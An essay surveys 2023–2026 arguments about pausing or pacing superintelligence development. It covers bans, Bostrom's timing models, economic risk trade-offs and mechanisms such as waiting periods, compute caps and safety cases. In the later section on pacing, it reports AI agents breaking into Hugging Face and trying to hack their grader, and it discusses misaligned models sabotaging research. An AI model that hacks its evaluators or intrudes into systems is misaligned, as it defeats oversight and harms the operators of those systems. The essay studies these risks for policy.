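With Irving's odds, danger is as likely as safety in the worked example, and building today is worth minus 50. A developer should therefore wait, even without expecting to learn anything. Resuming also becomes harder to justify. A developer who got no warning during the pause should go ahead only if the pause would have revealed more than half of all real dangers. If the disputes are as hard to resolve as Irving believes, researchers may take a very long time to meet that standard.

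### From six months to no fixed end

Calls for a halt have become more demanding since March 2023. That month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter proposed that companies and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, but the leading companies did not pause. It also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive, though it did not make this a condition for ending the pause.

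The institute's October 2025 statement made the end of a prohibition depend on scientific consensus and public support, not on a date. Browne, one of more than 800 prominent people who signed it, warns that humanity will not get a second chance to avoid engineering its own extinction.

In September 2026, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, called on governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another "warning shot" (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). According to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), there were already bills to do so in both the US and the UK. More than 70 British MPs and peers supported a ban, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

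Miotti had made the longer case in June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that the chance to impose a ban is running out. Governments can monitor advanced AI today because it requires scarce chips and data centres that use as much power as a small city. As algorithms and hardware improve, the resources needed to build a superintelligence could become too small to detect, perhaps within a few years. So a government that puts off a ban to learn more may lose the ability to enforce one.

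The latest call for a pause came on 1 December 2026 from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In July its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his co-authors had asked the US and China for a "verified slowdown". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that under this plan several companies would continue towards superintelligence slowly and openly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, now wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal.

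Lifland was replying to Amodei, who had written the day before that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. Amodei believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years.

Lifland wants to halt research as well as training because the AI Futures Project estimates that delaying a large training run by six weeks while research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that is right, a repeat of the 2023 pause, which applied only to training, might achieve much less today than its length suggests.

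These proposals differ most in how a halt would end. Under the 2023 letter, companies could have resumed after six months whether or not anyone had learned anything. The 2025 statement requires scientists to agree first, so if Irving is right that their disagreements will last until it is too late, the prohibition could become permanent without anyone choosing that.

In his June essay, Miotti gives no condition for lifting a ban. He says no technical solution is in sight, and that even if one scientist found a solution, another company or country could still rush ahead without it. Option value cannot justify a ban with no condition for ending it, so his case has to depend on the size of the danger.

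Lifland would resume development if researchers knew with high confidence how to build such systems safely. He would also resume if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, in which case he wants the US to continue as slowly as it can without losing. Development would then restart even if it had become no safer. This is a reasonable plan for someone who fears a Chinese superintelligence more than an American one, but it implies that the choice not to build may stay open only as long as a rival also holds back.

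### If every act is irreversible

Some people object that the contrast is false because, as Sunstein noted, every decision is irreversible in some sense. Supporters of waiting usually reply that large changes tend to be less reversible than small ones. This seems right as a rule of thumb, because a large change gives more people time and reason to build their lives around it and destroys more of what they would need to go back. But there are many exceptions. In 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night, and it could have moved back. In 1859 a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits for hunting, and the country has never got rid of their descendants.

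The rule would also have required delaying the industrial revolution. Defenders of the rule can answer that good results do not prove the original gamble was wise, and that people in the eighteenth century could have done little with extra time to foresee the effects of steam power. The second answer is better, but it makes the case for delay depend on whether people today could use the time well.

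A worldwide halt lasting decades would also be a large change. It would need inspectors, new laws and agreements between rival governments, and some of its effects would be permanent. The reply about size therefore supports only a modest presumption that people should look carefully before making a big change. To show that building is harder to undo than pausing, supporters of waiting need the more specific claim that a superintelligence could prevent people from correcting it, whereas nothing about a pause would physically stop people from ending it.

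### The most contested premises

Many critics of Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the claim that people could not correct a superintelligence. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that their thesis depends on three questions they do not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible, but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98 per cent likely. These are good objections to a prediction of near-certain doom, but they do less to weaken the case for waiting, which requires only a serious risk that people could not correct the system.

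The premise that time brings knowledge or safer methods is more open to challenge, because even people who want to wait disagree about it. Irving hopes theory and small experiments can reveal enough, while Miotti sees no technical solution in sight. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that regulators would recognise when the evidence was still too weak. Many developers think people will learn what they need only by building more capable systems.

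Pausing would leave people physically able to build transformative AI later, but that option might not survive politically, since a pause might never end and a rival might not join it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also disputes the claim that delay does little harm compared with building, because the loss is total for people who die during a pause.

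## The case that delay is irreversible too

Someone who dies in the third year of a ten-year pause gets nothing from the safer superintelligence that follows. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that anyone weighing a pause has to count them.

Bostrom did as much as anyone to persuade people that AI might cause human extinction, and he still thinks it might. But in this paper he takes the person-affecting view and asks what timing would be best for people alive today. He leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He also leaves out future generations, which greatly affects the answer.

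### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the chances add up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that opponents of superintelligence often make, because a person who refuses to play is unharmed, and he argues that humanity has no such safe option.

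Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

The comparison depends on that expectation. Heart patients accept a dangerous operation because surgeons have repaired hearts before, but nobody has reversed ageing in a human. The comparison also assumes that no safer treatment exists. If both assumptions hold, deaths during a pause are a permanent loss caused by waiting, like the extra loss in the worked example above, and Bostrom's models estimate how much delay can be justified.

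### Where 97 per cent comes from

The simplest model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Let x be the probability that launching immediately kills everyone. People have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and Bostrom assumes that they would have 1,400 with it. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or, rearranged,

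x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73. This is rough, since people who have reached 30 can expect to live past 73, but using 45 years instead would lower the limit only to 96.8 per cent.

The 1,400-year figure matters far more. In rich countries, between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Someone whose yearly risk stayed at 0.07 per cent for ever would live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Bostrom calls this estimate conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, but it is conservative only if superintelligence ends ageing. If superintelligence only added 20 years to people's lives, the highest worthwhile risk would be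 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

### How long to wait

Most people who want a pause are not proposing to give up superintelligence for ever, so Bostrom next lets safety improve with time. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction, g, each year. Meanwhile people die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40, which would drop to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The delay that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

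t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g).

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

The idea behind the formula is that people should wait as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk by more than the share of people who die that year. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year. At a risk of 50 per cent, a year's work removes 5 percentage points, while 2.5 per cent of people die, so waiting is worthwhile. At 20 per cent, the work removes only 2 points. The same 2.5 per cent of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the gain and loss from waiting are nearly equal. At 5 per cent, the work removes only half a point, and launching at once is better.

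Both slow and fast progress in safety work can shorten the best wait before launch. If the risk halves every year, the best wait is only 3.9 years for a system that starts at 50 per cent risk. If safety work achieves nothing, waiting for it is pointless, so launching immediately is best even at 95 per cent risk, though at 99 per cent it is best never to launch.

Bostrom then makes three adjustments, the first of which is to discount the future at 3 per cent a year, for people who care less about a benefit the later it comes. This favours waiting, because most of the 1,400 years are centuries away. At that rate, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, while the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the highest worthwhile risk falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

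The second adjustment makes life after a successful launch twice as good, which favours launching sooner, but only up to a limit. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people facing a 50 per cent risk that fell by a tenth each year should wait about 3.6 years to improve their chance of reaching it.

Third, people may value each extra year less the more years they already expect. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. Bostrom uses a typical estimate of this reluctance from health economics, which again lengthens the wait.

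The table gives the best delays when the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
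| Extra years worth less and less | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

None of the adjustments changes the answer much at this rate of progress. A person who thinks the risk is 50 per cent should want a delay of roughly seven to eleven years, much longer than the six months people asked for in 2023. Even on the best launch date, the system in the last row that starts at 50 per cent still has about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

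### The old, the sick and the poor

These are averages over everyone alive, and people's interests differ. An 85-year-old may not live through an eight-year delay, while a healthy teenager almost certainly will. A person whose life is miserable has less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

Many ethical theories give extra weight to those who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this shortens the best delay, though he gives no figures. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

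The argument would reverse if life had little further value after about 70, a view Bostrom calls the "full cup". The old would then have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose years they could otherwise expect to live. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. If sick people of that age want to go on living, he has good reason to think rejuvenated people would too.

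### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

The models so far assume that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after the first superintelligence exists and before anyone deploys it widely. Until the system exists, researchers have to work with theory and weaker systems. After that, they could study it directly and use its abilities to help them, although they would soon have solved the easier problems.

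In one of his scenarios, the system arrives in five years, and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. It then falls by 70 per cent a year for three and a half months, 25 per cent a year for a year, 5 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. If the risk today is 20 per cent, the best pause before deployment is about nine months. At 50 per cent it is sixteen months, and at 80 per cent a little over two years.

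Bostrom also considers developers who could make the system arrive sooner. In the same scenario, at a risk of 20 or 50 per cent, he concludes that they should build it immediately and then pause for sixteen months, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On his assumptions, hurrying in the 50 per cent case brings deployment forward by five years but raises the chance that the launch kills everyone from about 20 per cent to 26 per cent.

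A pause at this stage would also let developers run tests. In Bostrom's model, they run one each time the risk has fallen by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Testing lengthens the average wait in some scenarios and shortens it in others. In one scenario, the average wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4 per cent to 16.9. Existing people still gain, because developers can release systems sooner if they pass early tests and hold back those that keep failing.

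The advice assumes that developers can study a superintelligence before taking the irreversible step. In the model, AI can kill everyone only at launch, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the danger might begin while the system is still in the laboratory. Building the system quickly to study it would then leave developers less prepared for the most dangerous moment.

The pause also has to be feasible. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions. This needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But in early 2026 he judged that any lead was only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses in his tables. A government-imposed pause could last longer, but he worries that it might become permanent, or push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries. He stresses that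 his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

These pauses are short because of how fast people die today. If mortality fell to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as the system existed, the best pause in the 50 per cent case would rise from sixteen months to more than six years. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing medicine could postpone the best launch date considerably. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such medicine is without superintelligence. They add that cryonics, the preservation of bodies at very low temperatures, might make some deaths during a pause reversible. Bostrom has replied that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but that longevity research has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

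### Whose losses count

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out separately.

The person-affecting view determines whose interests count, but not what those interests are. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and the world they live in to be one they can understand. Someone who takes the person-affecting view could count all these wishes, because the people who have them are alive now.

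Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a longer delay but concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world better than they do today. He did not answer the most important of Kulveit's examples, the wish that the world should not end. He said it belonged in an analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he had "lamely" set aside.

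Participants disagreed about how strong this wish is. One pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and said that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily until death. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the present population than on future generations, and often leave them large debts. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. The evidence suggests that most people care about humanity's future, but less than about their own families.

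Even a modest concern for future generations would change the result. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for existing people is 9.4 years, which leaves a risk of 19 per cent at launch. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for future generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6 per cent.

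Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of people who die. The simple model then treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Each gives an average of 42 years per person, which is more than 40. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all whether humanity continues has a reason to think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

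Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching at such a risk would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are reasons to prefer a gamble shared by everyone to killing people at random, but they do not make the gamble a good one. A company that launched a system it thought 97 per cent likely to kill everyone would also be doing much more than allowing technology to progress.

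The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), criticises Bostrom for publishing the analysis in this form. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study this question now and leave future generations for later, especially since the people who run AI companies may welcome the answer. This is a fair worry about how people will use the paper, but it does not show that the calculations are wrong.

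Häggström's point about consent is harder to answer. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. When Kulveit raised a similar objection, Bostrom answered that a surgical patient makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform that decision.

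But this operation would have eight billion patients, and by Bostrom's own account the old and sick should want it sooner than the young and healthy. A surgeon is not permitted to operate on a whole ward just because the average patient would benefit. However, a pause also imposes a choice on people who might have refused it, since a dying patient who would gladly take the risk cannot have the operation alone.

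### More wealth or more years

Economists have also asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), whose title refers to the probability that AI causes human extinction, compares two futures for a planner who wants the best for humanity. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year. In the other, AI takes over. If it is aligned, growth is much faster, and if it is not, everyone dies at once.

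The highest risk worth taking is 1 minus the ratio of the slow future's value to the fast future's value. This has the same form as Bostrom's 1 − 40/1,400, but uses well-being from consumption instead of years of life.

The extinction risk that the planner would accept depends mostly on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner would accept a 45 per cent risk if the coefficient is 1, 0.28 per cent if it is 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent if it is 2. The drop is large because well-being can grow without limit when the coefficient is 1 or less, but has a ceiling when it is higher. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, in line with most estimates. With such values, they calculate that people today are already within 1 per cent of the ceiling, so even enormous wealth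 could add very little.

The exact figures may be unreliable, because they imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive, which seems far too much. If the true multiple were 50, the same formula would give limits of about 68, 9 and 1 per cent. Risk aversion would still make a large difference, but a planner with a coefficient of 1.5 could accept a risk about thirty times the published limit.

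The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value, but the planner will accept much more total risk if AI also reduces mortality.

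This helps explain why Bostrom's limits are much higher than those of Growiec and Prettner. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, but another healthy decade may be worth almost as much as the one before. People who already live comfortably therefore have little reason to risk extinction for more wealth, and their strongest reason to hurry is that AI might keep them alive.

Growiec and Prettner also give a reason to be more careful with humanity's life than with one's own. Relatives and descendants can carry on after a person dies, but nobody can after extinction. They cite work by Robson and Samuelson suggesting that evolution should make people more averse to a risk that strikes everyone together than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. If so, a patient's willingness to undergo dangerous surgery is a poor guide to what risks humanity should take. Growiec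 and Prettner add that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or company heads who, judging by their public lives, seem unusually unafraid of existential risk.

### If future people count

By contrast, "Astronomical Waste" (Bostrom, 2003) argued that people who count future generations equally should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. Each year of delay in settling the universe means that an immense number of possible lives are never lived. But the universe will remain habitable for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

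Bostrom planned to apply this impersonal view to the timing of superintelligence as well, but left that for later work, which he says might never get done. For a rough estimate of the difference it would make, suppose that only humanity's survival counts, and that dangers other than AI have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity each year. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years, by which time the risk is just under 1 per cent. The basic model for existing people gave 9.4 years and 19 per cent, because it counted individual deaths against waiting.

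Delay can still do permanent harm on this view, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. If the risk from other dangers were 1 per cent a year, the best delay would be about 17 years. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues more generally that superintelligence could reduce other threats, such as synthetic biology. Delaying it therefore tends to lower the total risk only if AI accounts for a large enough share of that risk.

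Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a 2020 paper and later work with Philip Trammell, argues that slow growth can itself be dangerous. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which it is advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In the later version, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, the yearly risk of extinction is proportional to

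C^ε × x^β

where C is consumption, x is the share of output that people consume instead of giving up for safety, and ε and β set how strongly each affects the risk. Growth raises C and so makes the world more dangerous. But as people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they lower x. The risk first rises and then falls. Slower growth means spending more years near the peak, so faster growth can improve humanity's chances in the long run even if it raises the danger at first.

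This gives people who care about future generations a reason to avoid stagnation. The argument holds only if spending on safety rises fast enough, and Growiec and Prettner note that a failure to coordinate could prevent that. It also applies more to dangers that threaten humanity every year, such as nuclear war, than to the one-time risk of launching a misaligned superintelligence. Faster progress can shorten the time humanity is exposed to yearly dangers, but it does not make the launch safer.

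## The case for continuing while keeping the ability to stop

A third option, between building at full speed and stopping today, is to continue while making sure that people could stop. Those who favour it accept that a failed launch could not be undone and that delay leads to deaths, but they doubt that anyone yet knows how much delay is right. So they want to start developing the means to slow down now, and use them when the evidence calls for it.

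### Building the brakes

The fullest statement of this view is a March 2026 essay by Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. In his view, developing AI safely depends on three abilities: making each new level of capability safe (safety progress), telling how dangerous the next step would be (risk evaluation), and holding back when that step is too dangerous (capability restraint).

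Safety research takes time, and if it is not ready for the next generation of systems, only restraint can provide more time. Carlsmith thinks that people who oppose restraint often avoid this point. If they admit that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down, then opposing restraint means accepting that humanity dies in those cases.

To judge how much restraint would be worthwhile, Carlsmith first imagines a world that could start and end a slowdown at will, with no side effects. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects safety research to achieve that easily for some years,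 though maybe not for decades.

Bostrom's figure for yearly deaths, one in 40, was more than three times Carlsmith's 0.75 per cent. Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years, but it could not hold for a long delay, because people who died at a constant 0.75 per cent a year would live another 133 years on average.

Carlsmith also criticises some supporters of restraint for sometimes talking as if a pause would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1 per cent, without asking how fast the risk is falling. He also objects when they demand something like a formal proof of safety before anyone resumes. Other dangers continue during a pause, so he wants people to keep weighing the benefits of another year of pausing against the harms.

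The earlier worked example shows when continuing while keeping the ability to stop is better than pausing at once. Suppose that continuing reveals a real danger with probability d, as a pause would, and that developers then manage to stop in time with probability b. Continuing is worth 40 + 40 × d × b, while pausing is worth 36 + 36d. If d is 0.5, continuing is better when b is above 0.7. If people learn more by building, so that continuing reveals three-quarters of dangers and a pause only half, b only has to be above about 0.47. These calculations leave out any losses from maintaining the ability to stop, which favours continuing, but they also assume that a pause would hold, which favours pausing.

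Measures for stopping AI development may become less likely to work if nobody prepares them. *The Closing Window* (2026), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. A similar worry led Miotti to call for a ban now, but it is an equally good reason to start work on inspection and enforcement before anyone has decided to stop.

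### Stopping and approving

Carlsmith calls halting development "red-lighting" and approving a further step "green-lighting". The simplest proposals for a ban deal only with red-lighting. He thinks a workable system also needs a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough, and room for safety research and harmless uses in the meantime. Governments would be more willing to join such a system, and he doubts that they could keep up a complete halt for decades.

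He therefore warns against picturing one long pause, after which the race resumes as before. His model is closer to a responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises not to move to more capable systems until it has safeguards to match. The check would apply at each new level, and its standards could change if, for example, unapproved projects were catching up.

Such a system could rely at first on controlling computing power, since a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and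 a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, or faster if AI did the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could enforce a pause for at least a few years.

Approving further steps is easier within one country than between rivals. An aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any, and manufacturers trust it to keep their designs confidential. An international AI inspector would also need to see how a system works to judge whether it is safe. If some inspectors secretly worked for a rival government, they could pass the design to a hidden project and shorten the time the pause was meant to gain.

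### How restraint can do harm

This difficulty leads to Carlsmith's greatest worry, concentration of power. If no neutral body can inspect everyone, governments may merge all advanced development into a single project, or let one country enforce the rules through military superiority. Whoever decided what others could build would then also control the most powerful systems. Algorithms make the problem worse, because researchers can work on them without a huge data centre. To be confident that no one was doing so in secret, governments might need surveillance that Carlsmith considers much more frightening than controls on chips.

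He does not think every kind of restraint has this effect. A company that drops out of the race gives nobody else new authority, and ordinary regulation within a country leaves many companies free to compete. Unrestrained development could also concentrate power, and a slowdown might give people time to prepare checks against that. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and setting their authority to expire.

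Restraint could also let authoritarian governments overtake democratic ones, and badly designed rules could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Carlsmith therefore accepts that it might be right to go ahead despite a significant risk of misalignment if the only available ways of stopping were worse. A world government that nobody could remove might itself be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, so the choice may be between two irreversible losses, although someone who thinks extinction nearly certain will find going ahead reckless.

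### From an option to a speed limit

During 2026, leading AI companies and many of their employees came to support some version of this position. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its AI system, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead. To be credible, a joint pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges whether those conditions have been met.

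The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for tools to control the pace, not for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it and added that laboratories should start designing such tools before the government got involved. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes another signatory, the policy analyst Dean Ball, as saying that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. They expected AI research by AI to accelerate progress and were preparing to limit that acceleration.

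*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argued that it was time to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

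His plan had three steps. Each company would admit independent evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call that day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman promised that OpenAI, too, would admit independent evaluators, in a reply that the blogger Manton Reece reproduced.

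On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the title does not refer only to systems far beyond human ability. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments are a start on oversight, but they do not set a pace for AI development.

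In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way of pacing the most advanced development.

Anthropic took some steps on its own. It planned to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

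Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic lost confidence in safe development, but he did not give the details that the company had said in June a credible pause would need. Even if the company kept its word, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the condition had been met.

### How the mechanisms work

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the political analyst Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so opponents attack things its supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits that might never come. The main proposals for pacing work in quite different ways.

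Embedded evaluators work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They examine the company's models and how it trains them, check whether it follows its own safety rules, and report incidents. They don't slow anything down by themselves, but the other mechanisms depend on someone being able to see what a company is doing. In October, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

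Under a waiting period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until some time had passed. Amodei suggests that the law initially set the period at 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it. The wait would slow recursive self-improvement, but the company could keep doing research with its older models in the meantime.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, proposes a stricter version, under which only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier could help with AI research. A misaligned model would then have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would probably also get to use each model before its developer could use it to help build the next one. People who doubt that AI will speed up research very much should find the rule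 easy to accept, because if they are right, developers will lose little by following it.

Caps on computing power limit research more directly. In one example from the AI Futures Project, companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies could still earn money from their existing models. If the share for customers rose to 100 per cent, the cap would amount to a pause.

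Safety research and capabilities research overlap, and a regulator may not be able to tell them apart. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety allowance to improve its products would pay for the computing power and share what it learned with every competitor. But companies required to publish everything might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. Auditors would also have to stop companies from getting around the cap, for instance by paying an outside firm to generate training data with their own models.

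Under a capability threshold tied to safety evidence, a developer whose model reaches a certain level must show that its safeguards are good enough before continuing. The developer would set out this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. A threshold can hold back a dangerous model indefinitely and let a safe one through at once, whereas a waiting period ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone has learned anything. The threshold also gives companies a reason to choose safer designs, even expensive ones.

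The weakness of thresholds is that someone has to judge the risk. In an illustration by the AI Futures Project, independent assessors hold each of three companies to about a 1 per cent risk of irreversible AI takeover per month, which would mean a combined risk of roughly 40 per cent over a year and a half. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use their estimates to punish a company it disliked.

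In August, the AI Futures Project thought a well-run system of safety cases would be best in the long run. It also pointed out that a fixed cap adds most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, when that time is worth less. Amodei also prefers thresholds. But Lifland now argues that safety cases are the wrong way to set the pace at present, and favours caps on computing power for research. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, suggests combining research computing limits that change as capabilities rise with a tax on deploying very capable systems, because he thinks a single pause would not give people the most time at the capability levels where they need it.

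### How much time they would gain

In December, Lifland published estimates of how much Amodei's measures would delay the arrival of AI that can fully automate AI research and of AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
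| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

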